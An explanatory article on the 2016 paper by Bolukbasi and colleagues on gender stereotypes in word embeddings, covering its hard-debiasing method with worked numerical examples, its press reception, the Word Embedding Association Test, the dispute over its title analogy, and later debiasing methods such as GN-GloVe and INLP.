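# The influence and reception of the 2016 word-embedding debiasing paper by Bolukbasi, Chang, Zou, Saligrama and Kalai

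## What the 2016 paper found and how it removed gender from word vectors

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) is a research paper about gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the tables of numbers that much language software of the 2010s used to represent the meanings of words. Tolga Bolukbasi of Boston University wrote it with Kai-Wei Chang, James Zou and Adam Kalai of Microsoft Research New England, and Venkatesh Saligrama, who belonged to both institutions. They showed that an embedding built from ordinary news articles associates occupations with women or men much as popular stereotypes do, and they proposed a way to remove those associations. The paper appeared at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, and became one of the most cited works on bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language.

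### Word embeddings and analogies

A word embedding gives each word a list of numbers, called a vector. A program learns these numbers from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace the idea to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with the same meaning, such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor", appear in the same surroundings. Word2vec, a widely used program, starts with random vectors and adjusts them as it works through the text. When "apricot" appears beside "jam", the program moves their vectors closer together and moves the vector for "apricot" away from those of a few random words.

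Two words count as similar when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and it is 0 for vectors at right angles. Bolukbasi and his co-authors first scaled every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

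Differences between vectors carry meaning too. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Tomas Mikolov and colleagues described what became the stock example, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to "queen". This works because the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". Jurafsky and Martin point out that the nearest vector is usually one of the three input words, so programs exclude those words by rule. This exclusion later contributed to a dispute over the analogy in the 2016 paper's title.

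### Stereotypes in the Google News vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues worked mainly with a public word2vec embedding trained on Google News text, which represents each of 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers. For most experiments they used only 26,377 common lower-case entries. The vector arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen" also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

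Counting which words appear together would have missed this. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse" because writers tend not to mention the expected gender, so a count would make nursing look like a man's job. An embedding reflects all the contexts in which a word appears, and in the Google News vectors "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

In the first systematic test, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far each occupation falls along the line through "she" and "he" (its projection on that line). Homemaker, nurse and receptionist came out furthest toward "she", and maestro, skipper and protégé furthest toward "he". Ten US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The projections and the ratings had a Spearman correlation of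 0.51 (this compares two rankings, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none). The paper calls this correlation strong, though moderate seems fairer. The occupations fell in much the same order in a second embedding, which a different algorithm, GloVe, had learned from web pages. The correlation between the two embeddings was 0.81, so neither Google News nor word2vec alone can explain the pattern.

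In the second test, the program searched for whole pairs of words instead of one missing word. It looked for x and y such that x is to "she" as y is to "he", and scored each pair by the cosine between (she − he) and (x − y). It rejected any pair whose vectors lay more than a distance of 1 apart. Without that limit, the best partner for the vast majority of words was "her".

Ten workers judged each of the top 150 pairs on whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. The paper counts 72 pairs as gender-appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 as stereotyped, including sewing and carpentry, nurse and surgeon, and cupcakes and pizzas. Its text gives the threshold as five or more of the ten workers, but the votes in its appendix fit a threshold of six. With a threshold of five, 38 pairs count as stereotyped. The questionnaire may also have influenced the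 raters slightly, because it gave "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman" as a sample stereotype, and three of the seven pairs with nine or ten stereotype votes matched a nurse or midwife with a doctor. Still, the share of stereotyped pairs is close to the 21% found earlier when workers rated 1,000 pairs for a workshop paper by the same five authors, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016).

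### The gender direction and two kinds of bias

A single pair of words is an unreliable measure of gender because words have other meanings and uses. "Man" can also mean humanity, or serve as a verb or an exclamation, and one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she and he, her and his, woman and man, Mary and John, herself and himself, daughter and son, mother and father, gal and guy, girl and boy, female and male. They took the difference between the two vectors in each pair and applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction explained most of the variation, whereas with ten random vectors each component explains only slightly less than the one before. They called this the gender direction and wrote it as g, a vector of length 1.

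To check the pairs against human judgment, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition and others associated with women or men by stereotype. They then guessed each word's gender from which member of a pair, such as "she" and "he", was closer to it. Depending on the pair, the guess was right for 75% to 93% of the definitional words and 75% to 91% of the stereotypical ones. The direction from "he" to "she" therefore tracks stereotype about as well as definition, and a word's position along it does not show which of the two is responsible.

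Bolukbasi and colleagues used a word list to separate gender-specific words, such as "mother" and "businessman", which have a gender by definition, from all other words, such as "nurse", which they treated as gender-neutral. They searched dictionary definitions for terms like "female" or "son" and pruned the results by hand to 218 gender-specific words. They then trained a linear classifier on the word vectors, with these words as examples, and used it to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million entries in the full set. In a test that gave gender-specific and gender-neutral words equal weight, classifiers of this kind were right about 95% of the time, so the vectors contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart. The researchers acknowledged that the choice of words is partly subjective. The 218 include "feminism" and "barbershop", while items of clothing count as neutral.

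With g and the list in hand, the paper defines two kinds of bias. Direct bias is a neutral word's link to gendered words, averaged over the set N of neutral words under study:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, a word with any overlap with g counts in full, and at c = 1 it counts in proportion to its overlap. Bolukbasi and his colleagues obtained 0.08 for 327 occupations at c = 1 and took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. The number is weak evidence by itself, because vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. The order of the occupations along the line is stronger evidence.

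Indirect bias is a link between two neutral words that arises from gender. For example, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", although reception work involves neither sport. To estimate how much of such a link is due to gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the part along the gender direction g from both vectors, rescaled them to length 1 and computed the similarity again. The fraction of the original similarity that disappeared was the gender portion. It was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and 35% for "waitress" and "softball". For "pitcher" and "softball" it was −1%, a reasonable result because pitchers do play softball. The measure excludes any trace of gender in the vectors that does not lie along g.

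### Hard debiasing, step by step

The historian Benjamin Schmidt had independently noticed gender bias in word vectors in 2015 and proposed removing all gender from them. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove it only from words that should be neutral, such as "receptionist", and keep it in words like "queen". Their main method, hard debiasing, starts by using the ten pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", to find the gender direction, g.

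The next step, neutralizing, applies to every gender-neutral word. The algorithm subtracts the part of the word's vector that lies along g, then stretches the remainder back to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

A made-up example in three dimensions shows the effect. Let g be the first axis, and let

- he = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)
- she = (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- nurse = (0.5, 0.5, 0.707)

All three vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two is their cosine. The cosine of "nurse" with "she" is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.707 × 0.8 = 0.87, and with "he" it is −0.3 + 0.57 = 0.27. Neutralizing sets the first number in the "nurse" vector to zero, which leaves (0, 0.5, 0.707), a vector of length 0.87. Dividing by that length gives (0, 0.577, 0.816). The cosine of "nurse" with both words is now 0.816 × 0.8 = 0.65.

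The scores are equal only because "he" and "she" mirror each other in this example, which real pairs seldom do. In the Google News vectors, both "male" and "female" lie on the female side of zero, though "male" does so only slightly. If female = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and male = (0.28, 0, 0.96), the neutralized nurse would score 0.49 with "female" and 0.78 with "male", a new imbalance in the opposite direction.

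The last step, equalizing, fixes this. For each gendered pair, the algorithm averages everything outside g, here 0.6 and 0.96, to get 0.78. It then places the two words at equal distances on either side of zero along g, far enough out to give each vector length 1. The pair becomes (0.63, 0, 0.78) and (−0.63, 0, 0.78), and nurse scores 0.64 with both. In the real vectors, this step dealt with cases such as "babysit", which was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", a larger gap than the general gender difference could explain. Equalizing also erases legitimate differences within a pair, such as the legal sense of "grandfather".

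Soft debiasing, the paper's alternative, applies a single linear transformation to all the vectors, chosen to preserve their dot products as closely as possible while shrinking the neutral words' component along g. A tuning parameter balances the two aims, and at the setting the paper used, soft debiasing removed less stereotyping than hard debiasing.

### Results, and the objection from society

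After hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 new analogies for "she" and "he" and had crowd workers judge them. The stereotyped share fell from 19% to 6%. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the debiased ones gave "physician". Appropriate pairs, such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer, remained. Counting every pair with at least five votes gives a fall from 25% to 9%, so the disagreement over the threshold does not affect the conclusion.

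However, some of this improvement was bound to happen. Equalizing makes "she" and "he" differ only along g, and neutralizing removes g from the neutral words, so any pair of neutral words scores exactly zero in the analogy search. A pair such as "nurse" and "surgeon" can therefore no longer appear, whatever else the two vectors still contain. The nine pairs that most workers still called stereotyped fit this account because each includes a word from the paper's gender-specific list, as with "hostess" and "bartender" or "maid" and "housekeeper".

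The vectors lost almost none of their general quality. Scores on two standard word-similarity tests went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0. None of these tests measures how well the vectors perform in a practical use such as ranking search results.

Bolukbasi and his colleagues had no independent standard for measuring indirect bias and offered only one example. Before debiasing, the five occupations furthest toward "softball" on the line between "softball" and "football" were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of sports, and later researchers found that much of the bias between neutral words survives the procedure.

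The authors also addressed a more basic objection, that word vectors merely reflect a biased society and that society is what needs fixing. They replied that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, so reducing bias in them, or at least not adding to it, could help in a small way to reduce bias in society. At a minimum, they argued, machine learning should not accidentally amplify it. They gave the example of a hypothetical search engine that uses word vectors to find computer science students. If two web pages differed only in the names John and Mary, it would rank John's higher because the vectors place male names closer to computing terms. This would make women in the field even harder to find.

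Bolukbasi and colleagues granted that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" might be statistically useful in some applications, but they recommended erring on the side of neutrality. They published their code and a debiased version of the Google News vectors online.

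## How the paper became known, and its pairing with the Word Embedding Association Test

### Reviews of an earlier draft

NIPS published five unsigned reviews of an earlier draft of the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Although the paper later became famous, these reviews were mixed. One reviewer found the idea interesting but the mathematics too simple, and concluded that the paper was not appropriate for the conference. Another liked the idea but saw little technical contribution. The only reviewer who claimed expert knowledge of the area recommended acceptance and called the work technically solid and timely.

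One reviewer asked how the debiased vectors would perform on standard language tasks such as finding names in a text, and another said the paper lacked an experiment showing that the method was useful in practice. The published paper contains no such tests. It does combine ten gendered word pairs to find the gender direction, much as a third reviewer had suggested. A request to examine how the distance limit in the analogy search affects the results went unanswered, and critics raised the issue again in 2019.

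The expert reviewer also objected to the draft's claim to "initiate the study of stereotypes in word embeddings", because a historian had already studied them. In the blog post *Rejecting the gender binary*, Schmidt (2015) had trained word2vec on about 14 million reviews of teachers from the website RateMyProfessors. He asked what the network of meanings would look like without the patterns that map onto gender, and he removed a separate dimension for each gendered pair. *Bookworm on vector space models* (2015), on the linguistics blog Language Log, recommended Schmidt's post within days. The published paper credits Schmidt with independent work, and its abstract no longer includes the claim to have initiated the field.

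Schmidt himself welcomed the paper in *Language is biased*, calling it exciting that a fairly simple set of tricks might make word embeddings less biased than they naturally are, and perhaps less biased than ordinary people. One reviewer had considered this simplicity a weakness.

### Press coverage and the question of who chooses

The press covered the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues months before the conference met in December 2016. Kai-Wei Chang's page for the paper lists stories from NPR, the *Daily Mail* and *MIT Technology Review*, which used the headline "How Vector Space Mathematics Reveals the Hidden Sexism in Language". The researchers also wrote a popular account for the Social Media Collective's blog, *Amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016). It included both offensive word pairs, such as "brilliant" and "lovely", and comic ones, such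 as "sausages" and "buns".

NPR's story, *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely*, which Connecticut Public also carried, explained the danger using the example of a company that sorts job applications. A program that uses word vectors can recognise that "JavaScript" is related to "computer programmer", which helps it find good candidates. If the vectors also associate programming with men, the program will rank men's résumés higher. The example is plausible but hypothetical, like the search engine in the paper, and nobody on the team had tested a working recruitment system.

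In *Is Your Computer Sexist?*, on Boston University's news site, Saligrama said, "The algorithm itself is pretty agnostic." It registers which words occur together, whether or not the documents are biased. The bias is in the data, here Google News, and a machine that learns from the world will learn its biases. Saligrama also stressed that nobody has to correct the vocabulary word by word, because a program given some biased words can predict which others are likely to be biased.

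He and Bolukbasi had begun to look at racial bias in the news articles and hoped to compare languages. The 2016 paper includes a preliminary look at racial bias. On the line between "minorities" and "whites", the occupations nearest "whites" included parliamentarian, legislator and lawyer, while those nearest "minorities" were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner. The team did not try to remove these associations.

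Kalai told NPR that the team was deliberately offering only a technique, and no debiased vectors. He said it was not computer scientists' place to decide which biases are good and which are bad. Advertisers of health products and people who study bias, for example, might need gender associations. Yet the paper advises readers to "use the debiased embeddings provided here as much as possible", and the team's code page offers such a file for download. This is hard to reconcile with what Kalai told NPR, because anyone who downloads the file accepts the team's decision about which words should be neutral. Kalai's main complaint was that programmers plug embeddings into larger systems without examining them, and a ready-made debiased file lets them continue to do so.

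The paper has kept its standing among researchers. The website Paper Digest, in its March 2026 edition, ranks it seventh among the most influential papers of the 2016 conference.

### The dispute over the title analogy

The computer-science blog post *Gender bias it is worse than you think* (2017) called the paper's title "wonderful". The title became the most disputed part of the paper after *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) examined how the standard analogy program arrives at its answers.

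The vectors for "man" and "woman" are usually close together compared with those for two different professions, so the vector arithmetic for "man is to doctor as woman is to" tends to land nearest to "doctor" itself. Standard code excludes that answer because it does not allow input words to be returned. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the Google News vectors returned "doctor". For the analogy in the 2016 paper's title, they likewise returned "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker".

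The ban stops the program from repeating an input word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". Without it, accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74% to 21%, often because of such repetition. The famous answer "queen" depends on the ban, as does the notorious "homemaker". But "queen" is the correct answer to its analogy, whereas it is unclear what an unbiased program should say about women and computer programming if "computer programmer" is not allowed.

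Nissim and colleagues also showed how much the results depend on the person making the query. The standard program completed the doctor analogy with "gynecologist" for "man" and "woman", and with "nurse" only for "he" and "she". Their most striking example came from a 2019 paper on racial bias by Thomas Manzini and colleagues, who had accidentally run their queries backwards. The first version of that paper reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", although the vectors had produced the reverse. Manzini and colleagues corrected the mistake in later versions, but they had found an offensive example even with the queries reversed.

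Chang answered the criticism on Twitter in May 2019. He said that an appendix to the 2016 paper discusses the problem, and that this was exactly why the team had designed a different algorithm and experiment to support its claim. The appendix does explain that the nearest word is often the input word and that the standard method excludes it. However, the introduction presents the "homemaker" result without this warning, and few people who read a paper's title go on to read its appendix.

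The separate experiment, in which crowd workers judged 150 pairs that the program had found by itself, is the better defence. This method also cannot pair "doctor" with "doctor", because a word minus itself leaves no difference to compare, but it searches for pairs without being given a word such as "doctor" to match. It selected "nurse" and "surgeon" because the difference between them is unusually similar to the difference between "she" and "he". The method would produce a top 150 even from vectors with little bias, but it does not determine how many of those pairs people will call stereotyped.

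Nissim and colleagues agreed that this method leaves less room for subjective choices, but they found it sensitive to its settings. At the paper's distance limit of 1, it paired "doctor" with "nurse" when the vocabulary had 25,000 entries, "midwife" at 50,000 and "gynecologist" at 100,000. By their count, "computer programmer" is entry 57,255, outside the 50,000 from which the crowd experiment drew its words. The analogy in the title therefore came from the standard method, and the raters' votes are not evidence for it.

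The title is thus poor evidence for the paper's thesis, but the crowd-rated pairs and the ordering of occupations still support it. Nissim and colleagues themselves wrote that embeddings encode human biases and that the problem deserves the field's full attention. The evidence they cited included a test that uses no analogies.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use to detect associations that people may not report or even notice. The IAT measures how quickly people respond when pairing concepts. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the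 pairings are reversed. WEAT replaces reaction time with the cosine between word vectors.

The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family terms. For each target word w, it calculates how much closer w is to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

It then adds up these values for each target set and takes the difference:

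S = Σ s(x, A, B) over X − Σ s(y, A, B) over Y

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the result. The program pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way and recalculates S for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger S than the original grouping. Two sets of eight names allow 12,870 divisions, so if the original grouping gives a larger S than nearly all of them, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

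The effect size, d, describes how far apart the two sets lie:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose A holds male words and B female words, and "engineer" scores 0.10, "scientist" 0.06, "librarian" −0.04 and "nurse" −0.08. The means are 0.08 and −0.06, the standard deviation is about 0.073, and d is about 1.9. If all four scores were ten times smaller, d would be the same. A high d therefore means that the two sets separate cleanly, even though the gap between their means may be small. Because the standard deviation covers both sets, d cannot exceed 2.

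Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors built from 840 billion words of web text. They reproduced all eight IAT findings they tried, including these six:

| Target words | Attributes | d in people (IAT) | d in word vectors (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
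| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns agree in direction, but, as the researchers warned, their sizes are not comparable. The IAT figures describe differences among people, while the WEAT treats words as its subjects. The WEAT value of 1.81 for careers therefore does not mean that the vectors have more than twice as much gender bias as the public.

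They also tested the names from an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Those names were also closer to pleasant words in the vectors. This fits the idea that associations in language contribute to discrimination, but it cannot show that they caused the employers' choices.

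A companion method compares the vectors with facts about the world. It scores each word by how much more strongly it is associated with female words than with male words, divided by the spread of its cosines with all of those words. For 50 occupations, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in 2015 who were women. For names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation with the share of women in the 1990 census was 0.84. Word vectors, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues had found stereotypes, thus also contain a good deal of accurate information about who does which job. The linguist Mark Liberman was not surprised. When a reader of the Language Log post *The new AI is so lifelike it's prejudiced!* asked whether the program was prejudiced or knew the facts, he answered "Neither one", because it had only the statistics of which words occur together.

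### Two papers that travel together

The pairing dates from August 2016, when Caliskan and colleagues posted a first version of their article that cited the debiasing paper as concurrent work. They had repeated their tests on the Google News vectors and found that the gender associations of occupations closely matched those in GloVe, with a rank correlation of 0.86. They noted that Bolukbasi's team had found a similarly high correlation with a different measure. This agreement is good evidence that neither result was an artifact of its method.

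In *Science*, Caliskan and colleagues described the debiasing paper as the work most closely related to their own and called the two complementary. They aimed to demonstrate human-like biases rigorously, while Bolukbasi and colleagues aimed to remove them. WEAT also does not need a bias direction, only a list of words for each side of a comparison. This helps with age and race, which have few convenient word pairs like "she" and "he". However, WEAT only produces a score and cannot remove bias from the vectors.

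Later writers continued to cite the two papers together but described them differently. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) places both in research that develops measures to document bias and algorithms to correct it. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) describes both as early attempts to measure bias, which leaves out the 2016 paper's debiasing method. The doctoral thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) cites the WEAT article for human-like bias in general and the 2016 paper for its example, the analogy between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". It repeats the analogy as a finding, without qualification, two years after Nissim and her co-authors had shown how the software produced it.

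### Removing bias or being aware of it

Citing the papers together can hide a sharp disagreement. Caliskan and colleagues were sceptical of debiasing in the first version of their paper, in a section headed "Awareness is better than blindness". They argued that word vectors absorb the whole range of human associations, and that no algorithm can settle which of these count as prejudice, because ideas of prejudice vary between cultures and change over time. The same association may also be harmful in one task and necessary in another. For example, a program that judges job applicants should ignore the link between nursing and women, but a historian who uses old job advertisements to estimate who did which work needs it.

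They compared an AI system to perception followed by action. They argued that debiasing changes what the system perceives and gives it an incomplete picture of the world, and that prejudice can still return through proxies, which are other features correlated with gender. They preferred to leave the knowledge in place and control how the system acts on it, just as people can learn not to act on their implicit biases. They admitted that this approach had no straightforward algorithm and would take long research with ethicists and cognitive scientists. In the meantime, they suggested choosing training texts with as little prejudice as possible.

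Narayanan put the case more bluntly in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on Princeton's CITP blog. "Bias is meaning", he wrote, and debiasing "necessarily harms meaning". Hal Daumé III, a researcher in language processing, objected in the comments that "male" may be correlated with "doctor" but is not part of what "doctor" means. He added that if meaning includes every such correlation, "bias is meaning" is true by definition. Bryson conceded that saying all bias is meaning might go too far, but she held that a word's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use.

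Caliskan and colleagues are milder in the main text of the *Science* article, where they recommend specifying what counts as acceptable behaviour, either through mathematical definitions of fairness in decisions or through systems that combine learned associations with explicit rules.

The debiasing paper does not cite this criticism, but it contains answers to some of it. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that the list of gender-specific words should ideally suit the application, which partly answers the point about context. They also considered proxies, which they called indirect bias, as their critics acknowledged. The benchmark scores hardly changed, which counts against the charge of lost meaning. Until someone builds a system that reliably governs its own conduct, erring on the side of neutrality offers some protection.

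The benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because those tests do not measure anything about gender. Hard debiasing places each neutral occupation at equal distances from "she" and "he", so comparing those distances can no longer help estimate women's share of a profession. The method is designed to remove that information. Whether the loss counts as damage depends on the task, and Kalai's remarks to NPR on this point are close to the critics' position.

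The warning about proxies, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's definition of meaning. If "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" still lie close together after debiasing, a program can recover the stereotype from that grouping, even though none of the words is closer to "she" than to "he" any more.

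## Later methods for removing gender from word vectors, and what they leave behind

### Confining gender to one coordinate

Kai-Wei Chang, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later helped to develop an alternative to its method. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) raised two objections to hard debiasing. First, the method relies on a classifier to find the neutral words, so it mishandles any word the classifier gets wrong. Second, it removes all gender information from neutral words, although work in medicine and social science may need that information. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues thank Bolukbasi, Zou, Saligrama and Kalai for helpful discussion.

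The new method, GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe), acts while the program is still learning the vectors. It splits each vector into a last coordinate, z, which holds gender, and all the other numbers, a, which should be free of it. Anyone who wants neutral vectors can drop z. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is GloVe's ordinary objective, which makes the dot product of two word vectors match, up to a constant for each word, the logarithm of how often the words occur together. J_D pushes male and female words apart in the last coordinate:

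J_D = −|Σ z over male words − Σ z over female words|

Because of the minus sign, a wider gap lowers the total, so "waiter" and "waitress" move towards opposite ends of z. J_E keeps gender out of the rest of the vector:

J_E = Σ (v · a)² over neutral words

Here v is the average difference between paired male and female words within a, and the program re-estimates it at the start of each pass through the data. GN-GloVe adds a penalty to the total loss when a neutral word leans either way along v, whereas hard debiasing sets this lean to exactly zero.

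GN-GloVe still needs word lists, though it doesn't need a classifier. Zhao and colleagues sorted the vocabulary using definitions from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and a sorting mistake would affect the vectors.

Zhao and colleagues also tested both methods on a practical task, which the 2016 paper had not done. They used different sets of word vectors to train a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, then tested it on WinoBias, a collection of paired sentences. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" refers to the CEO, which fits the stereotype. The partner sentence has "she" instead. A program free of stereotypes would score equally well on both kinds of sentence. The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of true links the program finds with the share of its proposed links that are correct.

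| Word vectors | Stereotyped sentences | Anti-stereotyped sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe, whole vector | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe, neutral part only | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

Hard debiasing roughly halved the gap and did slightly better than the neutral part of GN-GloVe. The whole GN-GloVe vector did worse than either, as one would expect, since it still includes the gender component z. All four versions scored within 0.6 points of each other on a general test of pronoun resolution, so reducing the gap had little effect on overall performance. The remaining gap could come from bias left in the vectors or from the text used to train the pronoun-resolution program, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

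GN-GloVe's clearest advantage was in telling definitional word pairs from stereotyped ones. The test was to pick, from four word pairs, the one most like "he" and "she". GN-GloVe picked the definitional pair, such as "waiter" and "waitress", 97.7% of the time, against 84.1% after hard debiasing. However, 20 of the 22 definitional pairs were seed words in its training. On questions about the other two pairs, its score fell to 75%, still far above the 25% for hard debiasing, though two pairs are a very small sample.

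### The stereotype in the neighbours

Both methods treat bias as a word's position along a gender direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) accepted that hard debiasing removes that direction perfectly, and they called the 2016 paper rigorous and well executed. But they argued that the direction only indicates bias and does not contain all of it, so removing the direction mostly hides the bias.

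The made-up nurse from the explanation of hard debiasing, together with a surgeon at (−0.5, −0.5, 0.707), shows how this can happen. Neutralizing turns "nurse" into (0, 0.577, 0.816) and "surgeon" into (0, −0.577, 0.816). Each now has a cosine of 0.65 with both "she" and "he", so neither has any direct bias. The second coordinate still separates them, because it is positive for "nurse" and negative for "surgeon". A receptionist at (0.5, 0.6, 0.625) has a cosine of 0.99 with "nurse" both before and after the procedure, so these two stereotypically female jobs are still neighbours.

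Gonen and Goldberg looked for this pattern in the published vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested whether it could predict the original gender of 4,000 others. For each word, they then counted how many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned male and compared that count with the word's own original bias.

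| Test | Before hard debiasing | After | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, so most of the gender information survived. Some of it is not stereotype, since the five most female words in the hard-debiased set included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", which we would expect to cluster together. The clustering test also used only the most extreme words. The professions are better evidence of remaining stereotype because none of them has a gender by definition, and their correlation fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

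Bolukbasi's team had named this problem indirect bias but had not measured it at scale. Gonen and Goldberg complained that the 2016 paper treated it "mostly as a nuance", whereas they considered it the real danger and dismissed stereotyped analogies as "party tricks". A program that screens résumés could learn from past hiring decisions to favour some words that men tend to use, and then also favour words with similar vectors, even if the word "he" never appeared. This example is hypothetical, like the earlier hiring examples, but the classifier test shows that the vectors contain the necessary information.

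### What a projection can guarantee

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, worked out what removing a direction does achieve. Word2vec and GloVe in effect compress a large table M, which records how strongly each word is associated with every other. Call a word w unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its two entries in M are equal. If the compression loses nothing, and the geometry of the vectors meets some further conditions, then

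M(w, man) − M(w, woman) = λ w · (man − woman)

where λ is a constant. Subtracting the part of w that lies along (man − woman) makes the right-hand side zero, so the two entries must be equal. The new vector for w is the one that training would have produced from a text in which w had the same association with both words.

This result is stronger than the 2016 paper's, but it covers only the pairs that define the direction. The vector from "policeman" to "policewoman" may point in a different direction, and a word can still be biased along that one. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that this may explain the clusters. Hard debiasing also departs from the conditions of the proof, because it scales all vectors to length 1 beforehand and removes only the main direction of its ten pairs instead of every direction they span.

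Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that the choice of words to neutralize mattered a great deal, which supports the first objection from Zhao's team. The 2016 list of gender-specific terms included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". With that list, projection preserved only 16.5% of the strongly gendered appropriate analogies in a set of Wikipedia vectors, but 80.0% of the stereotyped ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the list with a rule that neutralizes a word only if it leans more along a direction built from stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "midwife", than along the gender direction. With the rule, projection preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The test may favor the rule, which itself uses stereotyped analogies, but the difference is large.

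Projection can also remove too much. In *OSCaR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) pointed out that it disturbs the link between "pregnant" and words like "mother", a link that a program may need to resolve a pronoun. They proposed keeping the directions for two concepts, such as gender and occupation, but rotating them until they are at right angles. This breaks the link only between those two concepts, so gender can still affect a third.

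### Learning the directions from data

If ten hand-picked pairs miss most of the gender in an embedding, a program might find the rest. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, a team that included Gonen and Goldberg, introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector the part that lies along the direction the classifier used.
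3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until it does no better than guessing.

For the neutralized nurse and surgeon, the first classifier would use the second coordinate. Deleting it leaves both words at (0, 0, 0.816), which removes the stereotype along with every other difference between the two jobs. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates and lose much less, although each round still removes one dimension.

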